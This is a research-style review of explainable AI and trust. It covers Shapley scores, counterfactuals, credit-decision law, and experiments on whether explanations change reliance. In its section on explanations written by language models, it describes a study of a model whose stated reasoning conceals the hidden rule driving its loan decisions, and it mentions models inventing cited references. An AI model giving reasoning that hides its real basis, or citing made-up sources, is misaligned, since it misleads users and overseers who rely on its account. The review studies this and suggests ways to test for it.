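The account manager, the developer and the executive who bought the tool may all say they trust it but mean different things. In *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) draw on their experience with machine-learning projects at the European Central Bank, such as a tool that detects outliers in a securities database, to distinguish four roles. The views are their own, not the bank's.

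| Role | Task | What builds trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists and AI engineers | Build, run and maintain the model | Checks that the input variables make sense and that the model has not learned accidental correlations |
| Business experts | Act on the recommendations, and may have done the task by hand before | Time to run the tool alongside the old process, and reasons for its outputs that partly match what they already know |
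| High-stake decision makers | Decide whether to put the model into service | Overall figures on gains, on the likelihood of errors and on their consequences |
| End users | Use the final results, for example published statistics | Consistently high quality, and advance notice of changes |

The bank's end users may be members of the public who never see the model. The people other studies call end users, such as nurses with a sepsis alert, are closer to the bank's business experts. This distinction affects what a team should offer, since an overall accuracy figure may satisfy the manager who approves a tool but do little for the expert who has to justify one decision to an auditor. The table comes from practical experience, and Mougan and colleagues did not test whether meeting each need raised trust.

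### How trust changes as a system matures

Users of a new feature have no past performance to judge it by. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for at first trusted it mainly on faith, and only later based their trust on how dependable and predictable it was. People may therefore want to know how a system works at the start and care more about steady results later.

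Okuda and Uchihira (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in AI Systems*, looked for this shift from transparency to stability in organisations. They used a paid online service to survey 200 people responsible for promoting digital transformation, and received 171 valid responses. Respondents rated five aspects of trust on a five-point scale, including reliability, security and interpretability (the ability to explain how the AI reached an output). The researchers compared the answers across four phases: displaying data without a model, two phases in which people and the model share the work, and autonomous operation. Interpretability tended to matter less in later phases, and security mattered most in the autonomous phase.

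The statistical support is weak. For interpretability, p was 0.172, so differences at least this large would appear about 17% of the time even if the phases did not differ. None of the five aspects reached the usual 5% threshold. The survey also compared different people at one time instead of following the same people over time. Respondents in the earliest phase had no model to judge, and only 14 were in the autonomous phase. Promoters of digital transformation may also have different priorities than the people who work with the output.

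Interviews at Ericsson give some support for the idea, although there were only a few. One engineer did not at first believe in automatic routing for their part of the organisation but gradually came to see its benefits. Another wanted at least 85% accuracy and had little interest in how the tool reached its predictions.

Even a mature system keeps changing. Ericsson went from retraining its model every quarter to every week. Mougan and colleagues warn that after retraining, the explanation for the same case can differ from the one users saw before, and that business experts may take this as a change in the business itself.

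## What kinds of explanation can a product give its users?

A tool that marks a customer as likely to cancel could show the account manager any of the explanations below. They differ in what a program has to compute and in the mistakes users are likely to make when interpreting them.

| Kind of explanation | What the account manager might read |
|---|---|
| Scores for each input variable | "Falling usage +30 points, open complaints +20 points" |
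| Counterfactual | "This customer would not be on the list if the complaints were closed" |
| Similar past cases | "Three earlier customers like this one all cancelled" |
| Stated confidence | "Risk of cancelling: 60%" |
| Text from a language model | "Usage has dropped since March and the customer sounds unhappy with support" |
| Interpretable model | The complete scorecard, with this customer's points |

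Any of these explanations can describe the model accurately and still give the manager a wrong idea of the customer. Products often show the model's stated confidence in place of an explanation, although it gives no reason for the prediction.

### Scores for each input variable

These scores show how many points each input variable added to or subtracted from one particular output. Developers often calculate them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the input variables, and the winnings are the difference between this customer's risk and the average customer's.

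Suppose a model uses two input variables, usage and complaints. With no information about a customer, it estimates the risk at 10%, the average for all customers. The estimate is 30% if the model knows only that usage is falling, 20% if it knows only that there are open complaints, and 60% if it knows both. Usage therefore adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so the method averages its contribution over every order.

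| Order | Usage adds | Complaints add |
|---|---|---|
| Usage, then complaints | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Complaints, then usage | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The averages add up to 50 points, exactly the rise from 10% to 60%. Separately, the two variables add only 20 and 10 points. Together they add 20 more than that, and the averaging gives each of them half of the extra amount. For n input variables, the score of variable i is

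φᵢ = average over all n! orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of variables that come before i, and v is the model's estimate when only those variables are available. Ten variables already have more than 3.6 million orders, so software packages use shortcuts. The manager sees a bar chart, a list or, if the developers convert the scores as LinkedIn did for its sales staff, a sentence.

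Closing the complaints would not necessarily take 20 points off the risk and bring it down to 40%, though a manager could easily conclude that. The model might give this customer 25% with the complaints closed and usage still falling. The 20-point score is an average over situations in which some information is missing, while the manager is asking about one specific change.

The scores also describe how the model makes its predictions, not what causes customers to cancel. A customer who has already chosen a competitor may use the product less and complain more. Usage and complaints then predict cancellation well and get high scores, but apologizing for the complaints will not keep the customer. To learn what keeps customers, the company would have to try something on a random half of them and compare cancellation rates between the two halves.

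Related input variables cause another problem because the points are split between them. Suppose a developer adds the number of logins to the model, and it carries exactly the same information as usage. The customer's risk stays at 60%, but the scores become about 23 points for complaints and 13 each for usage and logins. Complaints now top the list, so a manager who reads only the first line sees a different main factor for the same customer.

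### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. To find one, a program searches for the inputs x′ closest to the customer's real inputs x that put the model's output on the other side of the cut-off. The user gets a single sentence, which is easier to read than a chart and seems to suggest something to do.

Suppose the tool marks everyone above 50%. A customer's score of 60% would fall to 25% if the complaints were closed, or to 15% if usage were steady. Either change would take the customer off the list, so a product that shows only one hides the other. If the team lowers the cut-off to 20%, closing the complaints is no longer enough, so the explanation changes even though the model and the customer are the same.

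Some products go further and advise the person what to do. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives several ways to word an explanation of a loan decision. In one, the lender approves an applicant with a credit rating of C and explains that a rating between D and F would have led to a refusal. A longer version adds that missing card payments for six months would lower the rating to D or worse. The loan model does not contain this information about how credit ratings work, so the lender has to find it elsewhere and keep it up to date.

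A counterfactual can also involve a change that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, or one that takes two years. In that time the lender may retrain the model and refuse the applicant again, even if they followed the advice.

### Similar past cases

A program can also compare the present case with past ones across the input variables and show the most similar, with their outcomes. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) presents a toolkit of explanation methods and demonstrates this one for a loan officer. The officer is considering an applicant called Robert and sees three similar earlier applicants, James, Danielle and Franklin. All three defaulted, and the officer decides to refuse Robert for the time being.

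The similarity scores on the same screen give much weaker support for the refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1, James's similarity to Robert is 0.690, but Danielle's is 0.114 and Franklin's 0.108. Franklin's accounts had been on file for 167 months on average, compared with 54 for Robert's, and Danielle had a seriously late payment on record, whereas Robert had none. The officer has one fairly similar case and two that are hardly similar, but people will remember that all three defaulted.

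A program that always shows three cases will do so even when none in the data is similar. The officer would also need to know how many similar applicants repaid. If the program searches only among applicants for whom the model predicted default, it will rarely show those who repaid.

### Stated confidence

The figure in "Risk of cancelling: 60%" is usually the model's own output. Users can read it as a 60% chance only if about 60 of every 100 customers with that figure go on to cancel. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its figures match outcomes in this way. If only 40 cancel, developers can find this out by counting and then correct the figure.

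A confidence figure that is correct for one group of cases may be wrong for another. *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predict which records in a European Central Bank securities database need correction. On all the test data, 96% of the issue dates that the model marked needed a change. Among just the records that staff had corrected in the interactive tool the model was intended for, it marked no issue dates. The experiment measured precision and recall, not calibration, but a confidence figure checked only on the larger data set could fail in the same way.

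Users may also mistake an item's position in a list for the model's confidence. In the same project, securities are ranked by the probability of an error multiplied by the size of the security. A security worth €10 billion with a 2% chance of an error (0.02 × 10 = 0.2) therefore ranks above one worth €100 million with a 90% chance (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). This is sensible for a central bank, but staff who do not know the formula will find few errors near the top and may conclude that the model is poor.

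### Explanations that a language model writes

Features built on language models can write their own explanations. A Shapley score or a counterfactual comes from a separate program that feeds inputs to the model and records the outputs. A language model generates its explanation as text, the same way it generates its answer, so the explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, which is researchers' term for matching what led to the answer.

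*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), a study of loan decisions, gives an example of how a product might request such text. A small language model writes a message to the applicant, followed by the word "Approved" or "Denied". The model is told to use an encouraging tone and avoid jargon and, for a refusal, to include the main reasons and some steps the applicant can take. A message could follow all these instructions and still leave out whatever determined the decision.

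*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) shows that a language model's written reasoning can leave out the rule that determines its decision. The researchers built a model that decides loan applications by a hidden rule, which follows the applicant's old loan through a chain of sales from one lender to the next. In one example, the model's written reasoning mentions a debt ratio of 39%, a credit score of 679 and a manageable loan amount, and ends in approval. When the researchers changed only the line naming the old loan, the model declined the same applicant. A loan officer reading the reasoning would have no hint of the rule. Because the researchers created this mismatch between reasoning and decision on purpose, the example does not show how often it occurs in ordinary products.

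The same test works on a feature in use. A team can change one input that is decisive according to the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with one that is not in the text. This takes many cases and some patience, but reading the text more carefully can't replace it.

A product can also cite its sources. A link to a paragraph in the company's travel policy lets an employee check whether the answer is right, though it doesn't prove that the model drew on that paragraph. For many tasks that check is what the employee needs, which fits with the large share of developers who told Stack Overflow that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Links mislead users when the source does not support the sentence, when the model has made up the reference, or when users take the presence of a link as proof and never open it.

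Phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" or "almost certainly" are also generated text. Developers can test them the same way as a percentage, by collecting a few hundred answers that contain each phrase and counting how many are correct. Without that count, nobody knows how often answers containing "almost certainly" are correct, and users will probably take the phrase to mean what it would mean from a colleague.

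### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin's 2019 article, which Paleyes and colleagues cite, calls for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions because an explanation of a complex model may not match the model. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong or incomplete somewhere, and the person relying on it can't tell where, a problem that interpretable models avoid.

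Part of this criticism does not apply to Shapley scores, because they add up exactly to the output, but they are still incomplete. Suppose a second model puts the risk at 40% with falling usage alone and 30% with open complaints alone, and, like the first model, at 10% with no information and 60% with both. Its scores are also 30 and 20 points, although the two variables do not reinforce each other in this model. A manager who sees only the scores could not tell the two models apart.

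The credit-scoring company FICO set a public challenge to explain a model of credit risk. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018) responded in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* with a model that needs no separate explanation. It groups the input variables into themes, scores each theme and combines the scores. They report that it was as accurate as other models.

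The usual reply is that accuracy can suffer. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, write that modern machine learning often outperforms traditional regression at predicting default, but that its opacity limits its use where regulators supervise lending. QuickBooks Capital, the small-business lender owned by the software company Intuit, measured the difference on its own loans. Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020), in *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, compared six types of model using the K-S statistic. If a lender refuses every application above some cutoff for predicted risk, the K-S statistic is the largest gap, across all possible cutoffs, between the share of bad loans refused and the share of good loans refused.

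| Type of model | K-S statistic |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 0.437 |
| Scorecard | 0.410 |
| Another method that combines decision trees step by step | 0.408 |
| Random forest | 0.390 |
| Neural network | 0.385 |
| Logistic regression | 0.335 |

XGBoost's separation of good and bad loans is 2.7 percentage points higher than the scorecard's, a relative gain of 7%. That may be well worth having for a large lender and for the good applicants whom a cruder model would refuse. But the scorecard came second, ahead of the neural network, so more complexity did not reliably bring more accuracy.

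Wang and colleagues made XGBoost easier to explain by forcing its predicted risk to move in only one direction as each input variable rises, so that, for example, a higher income can never count against an applicant. This restriction also improved the K-S statistic by 8% on average compared with unrestricted XGBoost. XGBoost's lead over the scorecard was about the same size, so it might have had no lead without the restriction, although the two comparisons used different test procedures.

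These results concern tables of financial data, where each input variable means something people understand. They are of little use for features that classify photographs or write text, whose inputs are pixels or words that don't correspond in any obvious way to the lines of a scorecard. For high-stakes decisions based on tables, it makes sense to build the interpretable model first and measure how much accuracy is lost by using it. The QuickBooks team could measure this because it built both kinds of model.

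Interpretable models can mislead too. People may read a scorecard's points as causes, as they do with Shapley scores, and few users could follow a scorecard with 200 lines.

### Legal duties: refusing credit in the United States

The law requires some products to give explanations. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that declines an application to give clear reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them (*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, 2022). Wang and colleagues trace such rules to errors in credit records, citing the Federal Trade Commission's finding that one in four consumers identified errors in their credit reports that might affect their scores. An applicant who learns the reason for a refusal can notice if it was based on a mistake.

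Lenders commonly state their reasons with standard codes, such as "Level of delinquency on accounts" and "Too few bank revolving accounts". About 100 are in use. With a scorecard, the lender finds the line that contributed most to the applicant's risk and sends the matching reason. For an XGBoost model, the QuickBooks team assigned each input variable to a code, computed the Shapley values for the application and chose the code of the variable with the largest value. QuickBooks Capital has assessed incoming applications this way since July 2019.

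The method always produces a reason, but another good model would often have produced a different one. When Wang and colleagues compared the codes from the scorecard and from XGBoost, the codes matched for about 52% of the riskiest tenth of loans and 42% of the least risky tenth. Wang and colleagues suspect the codes differ where no single reason dominates. An applicant with four weak points of similar size gets only one of them as the explanation, and may fix it without getting any closer to a loan.

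Missing data can reverse the reasons a lender gives applicants. For one input variable, about 85% of records had no value, and the missing values were recorded as zero. Only about 7% of these loans went bad. Among loans with a recorded value, the share that went bad fell from 62% at the lowest values to 17% at the highest, so higher values meant lower risk. But loans at every recorded value were riskier than those at zero, so a model that must choose one direction for the variable can learn that high values are bad. The lender would then give applicants the wrong reason, even though Shapley values would describe the model correctly. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check that the direction for each variable makes sense and to record missing values in a separate input variable.

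The applicant who receives the code is usually not the end user. When a loan officer makes the final decision using the model's score as guidance, the largest Shapley value explains only the score, and the officer may have refused the loan for another reason.

### The EU's right to explanation

European law contains two overlapping rights to explanation, the older of which comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Paleyes and colleagues cite legal scholars who found the GDPR's wording too imprecise to guarantee such a right. The EU's Court of Justice has since confirmed that the right exists, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the case. A customer wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm rated them as financially unreliable, and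 the credit-rating company refused to explain the rating, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles behind the actual result.

The newer right is Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons count as high-risk, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope (*New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).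 A model that scores only companies falls outside that category.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and BEUC concludes that it does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. Article 86 probably adds most when a person, such as a loan officer, makes the decision with the help of a model's output, because the GDPR right concerns automated decisions.

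Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 86 or its date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, also gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for provisions that the regulation did not postpone.

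It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's list. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which names credit scoring. The regulation's provisions on dates do not settle the dispute.

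The amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A bank that introduces a scoring model in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under the GDPR for automated decisions.

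## Do explanations raise trust and use in experiments?

In controlled experiments, explanations tend to raise users' trust somewhat, but they improve decisions only slightly more than the model's output alone does. Some explanations lower use, and some make people follow wrong outputs more closely. In most of these experiments, researchers give everyone outputs of the same quality, randomly choose who also sees an explanation, and compare the groups' decisions.

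### A price model that people could see into

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the common assumption that people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results.

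The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two input variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its internal numbers either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All four versions predicted the same price for the same apartment. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

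People who saw the numbers of the two-variable model of apartment prices were better at guessing its predictions than the other groups, so they understood it. But they did not follow it significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model with its numbers hidden, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the numbers corrected these errors less than people who could not.

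Information overload is the likely reason. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the numbers almost disappeared among participants who were also told that these apartments were unusual. In the third, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the numbers corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. Someone who has already looked at the apartment is more likely to have noticed its unusual number of bathrooms.

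In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

In a more recent experiment, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants saw explanations of the scores. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were wrong, participants who saw explanations gave ratings closer to those scores. The researchers had expected explanations to help people notice that a score did not fit the CV, but they seem to have made the wrong scores more convincing.

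Researchers interpret such results differently. Hunsicker and colleagues cite Bansal's experiment as a sign that explanations can lead to over-reliance, while Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, cite it as evidence that explanations raise trust. Both are right, because people who are more willing to accept any output benefit when it is right and lose when it is wrong.

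### Explanations compared with feedback on results

Ahn and colleagues compared explaining a model's predictions with telling people the outcome after each case. They ran the same experiment with 800 participants from one online panel and 711 from another. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw a prediction from a model that was about 79% accurate and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a bar chart of the input variables that mattered most to the model overall, and others saw a chart of those that mattered most for that couple. Within each group, some participants learned after every couple whether there had been a second date.

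Feedback raised the weight that people gave to the model's advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of these four estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. Combining charts with feedback brought no extra benefit. No participant reported difficulty understanding the model, so confusion probably doesn't explain the weak effect of the charts.

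Neither kind of chart made people's estimates significantly more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but by only 0.05 in the second, which could be due to chance. Even in the first experiment, accuracy improved less than trust did.

One reason is that feedback made people's use of the model more extreme. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of a second date and the model predicts 70%. With feedback, the share of revised estimates that went past the model's prediction, for example to 90%, rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it, for example to 40%, rose from 3% to 7%. When participants had followed the model and then learned that their own first estimate had been better, they gave its advice less weight on later couples. This resembles the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but on average feedback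 increased reliance here, possibly because participants could adjust every estimate instead of choosing once between themselves and the model.

Not every product can offer such feedback. An account manager eventually learns whether a customer has cancelled, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### When understanding the method lowers use

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, studied a task in which even the best decision often looks wrong afterwards. Their 609 participants ran an imaginary bakery and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of them and between 50 and 950 for the others. A control group had no algorithm. In the other five groups, participants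 spent 30 of the rounds writing down their own order, then seeing an algorithm's recommendation and choosing between the two. Each of these groups received different information about the algorithm.

| What participants saw | Share of recommendations followed | Trust afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and general information | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Also why the algorithm works as it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
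| Also how it calculates the order, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| No explanation, but the algorithm's total profit next to their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who saw both explanations followed the algorithm significantly less often than people who saw neither (p = 0.015). Those who saw only the calculation also followed it less often, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.074). From participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues conclude that people who understood the calculation believed they could do better themselves. But only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and participants would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed it.

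This is a problem for interpretable models, because the openness that lets users catch a model's errors also encourages them to overrule it when its judgement is better than theirs. The experiment doesn't show that this risk outweighs the benefit, because the algorithm was almost always the better choice and careful users had few errors to catch.

The group that saw the algorithm's profit reported the most trust, but it did not follow the recommendations significantly more often than the group without explanations. The researchers recruited the profit group in September 2022, four months after the others, so assignment to the groups was not strictly random.

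### Input variables that users recognise

An explanation that lists the most important input variables helps little if the user can't tell what they mean. Tang and Bosch (2025) tested this in *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, where "features" means input variables. In their study, 179 American college students predicted whether other students had passed a course, with help from models. The models' input variables came either from experts or from one of two automatic tools, Featuretools and TSFRESH. One expert variable was the number of a student's test scores above the class average. One TSFRESH variable was the trend in the average number of mouse clicks over the student's last five actions. Participants saw all variables in plain English, and in later rounds they also saw how important each variable was to the prediction.

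The table gives the average number of decisions per participant. Each row adds up to 12.

| Source of input variables | Correct decisions | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.71 | 2.41 | 0.88 |
| Featuretools | 7.89 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| TSFRESH | 6.77 | 1.81 | 3.42 |

Participants trusted the models with expert variables most from the start, and their trust hardly changed afterwards. The paper contradicts itself on which of the two automatic tools, Featuretools or TSFRESH, they trusted least. Participants rejected far fewer correct outputs from the models with expert variables, but they also accepted more wrong ones. This last difference was small compared with Featuretools and larger compared with TSFRESH.

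The models were right 70–75% of the time, so a participant who accepted everything would have made 8.4 to 9 correct decisions out of 12. Those who saw expert variables did about as well as that. They averaged about 32 seconds per decision, compared with 25 for TSFRESH and 23 for Featuretools, but the extra time does not seem to have helped them find the errors. Familiar variables made the models easier to accept, which is a gain for a feature that is nearly always right but a mixed result for one that is wrong in a quarter of cases.

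### Reasons written by a language model

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared visual explanations alone with the same visuals plus text written by a language model. Participants reported that they understood the AI's decisions better and trusted the AI more with the text. Each extra point of perceived understanding went with about 0.68 points more trust. Both ratings are self-reported, though, and a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand a model even if they couldn't say when it is likely to be wrong.

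*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested assistants that explain a model's advice in conversation, including one built on a language model. People who had explanations followed the advice too often, partly because of their greater trust and sense of understanding. Those who talked to the language-model assistant felt slightly more engaged, but the difference was not significant.

Both experiments concern explanations of another model's output. The risk is probably greater when a chatbot justifies its own answer, since the same model writes both the answer and the argument for it.

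### What the meta-analyses find

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis combining the results of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People with explained AI advice made better decisions than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better ones than people given the advice without an explanation (7,706 participants), so most of the benefit came from the advice. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect of explanations may be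 smaller still. The type of explanation (scores for input variables, counterfactuals or similar past cases) made no significant difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average, and by more in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). Because the comparison is between people with and without AI, this result is not directly comparable to Haag's, which looks less favourable. Experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The researchers treat the result on explanations as exploratory, partly because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

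People given explained advice can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the model alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Feedback may affect whether explanations help to close that gap. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from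 −0.18 to 0.48, so the combination may be no better than the better performer alone.

Feedback could plausibly make explanations work better, because people can't learn which explanations accompany wrong outputs if they never find out which outputs were wrong. But the evidence is limited. Only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies randomly varied feedback. Ahn and colleagues did vary it and found that explanations worked no better with feedback than without, though their participants had only ten scored cases to learn from, which may be too few.

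### Why the results diverge

Some disagreement arises because studies measure different things under the name of trust. In the bakery experiment, participants with widely varying demand followed the algorithm more often than those with steady demand (48% compared with 38%) but trusted it less (3.8 compared with 4.8 out of 7). They apparently doubted themselves even more than the algorithm. The trust ratings alone would suggest that uncertainty puts people off such tools, and the orders alone would suggest the opposite, so questionnaire results are weak evidence about use.

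The difficulty of the task may also matter. Showing participants how the algorithm calculates orders lowered use by 10 percentage points when demand was steady and by 4 when it varied widely, which would fit with people overruling a method mainly when the task looks easy. But with only about 50 people in each group, the difference could well be chance, and participants who saw both explanations showed the reverse pattern.

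Some evidence suggests that expertise affects whether explanations help. Ahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin in which no type of explanation helped people judge when to trust a model on a subject they knew little about. Among people who knew more, two of the four types helped modestly. For example, an account manager who knows that the customer's office was closed in August can use an explanation such as "falling usage +30 points", but someone without that knowledge can only accept or ignore it.

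An explanation can help most when it makes an output quicker to check. The note about unusual apartments showed people where to look, whereas the full list of the model's numbers gave them more to read and no reason to doubt the price. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this view by reanalyzing two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether reviews were positive. It estimates that ideal use of explanations could improve accuracy by roughly 10% in one task and 15% in the other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction. Most of that gain would come from helping people use information already in the text. In the experiment on deceptive texts, all three types of explanation improved people's actual decisions.

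By the same reasoning, a link to a source should help chatbot users more than a well-written justification, which only gives them a reason to agree.

### Paid online participants as stand-ins for users

Many of these experiments recruited people who do short online tasks for money. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $2.50 in their first experiment, so participants earned nothing extra for being accurate. Altintas and colleagues recruited college graduates, not bakers or inventory managers, for a session of about 27 minutes and tied a bonus to their profits.

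Recruiting this way makes large random groups affordable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartment prices partly because many ordinary people have thought about buying a home. Ahn and colleagues found much the same effects on trust in two panels with different screen designs. Altintas and colleagues cite research finding that such participants represent the general population better than the students laboratories usually rely on.

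But employees differ from the general population in ways that could change the result. They know the work, so they have something to compare an explanation with. They may also have to defend a decision to a customer or a manager, so an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't change the decision. They use the same tool for months, long enough to learn where it fails or to stop reading the explanations.

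It is unclear whether online experiments overstate or understate the benefit of explanations at work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers gained less from generative AI than other participants did, which suggests that experiments with them may understate the benefit of AI help. But that comparison covers different experiments with different tasks, and it concerns AI help as a whole rather than explanations. Trials at companies such as Siemens, Tapestry, Zara and LinkedIn avoid the problem because their participants used the tools as part of their jobs.

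## What happened when companies added explanations to working tools?

Siemens, LinkedIn, the clothing retailer Zara and the fashion group Tapestry have each studied how employees respond to seeing more or less of the basis for a recommendation. Only the Siemens study compared identical outputs with and without an explanation, and the explanation improved workers' decisions considerably. The other three studies are useful evidence about what makes employees follow a tool, but none isolates the effect of an explanation. LinkedIn gave its sales staff predictions and explanations together, Zara showed managers their own revenue results, which do not explain a recommended price, and Tapestry compared two different models.

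### Siemens: showing inspectors where to look

At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, workers inspect circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers from one shift to judge photographs of 200 boards, 28 of them defective, on a screen modelled on the factory's own inspection software. Next to each board, all the workers saw a picture of a faultless one and the same score from an AI model, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph that marks where the model detected a possible defect. Both groups had 35 minutes.

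Of the 56 workers who took part in 2021, the analysis excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, leaving 48 workers and 9,600 judgements. Including them did not change the conclusions. In 2024 the researchers ran a parallel online experiment in which 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that they rejected. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a worker who approved everything would be right about 86% of the boards.

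| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards. Workers who saw only its score did 7 percentage points worse than the AI alone, and workers with heatmaps did less than 1 point better than it. The AI's results imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, with 2 missed defects and 3 false alarms. Workers with only the score each overruled about 13 of its correct outputs, compared with about 3 for workers with heatmaps. This difference accounts for almost all of the improvement with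 heatmaps, because the AI made so few errors for workers to catch.

The heatmap probably helped because it made the score quick to check. A score of 70 indicates that something may be wrong with the board, but not where. A worker who searches the whole board for a few seconds and finds nothing may well decide that the AI is mistaken. With a heatmap, the worker can compare one marked spot with the picture of the faultless board. Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmap did not slow workers down.

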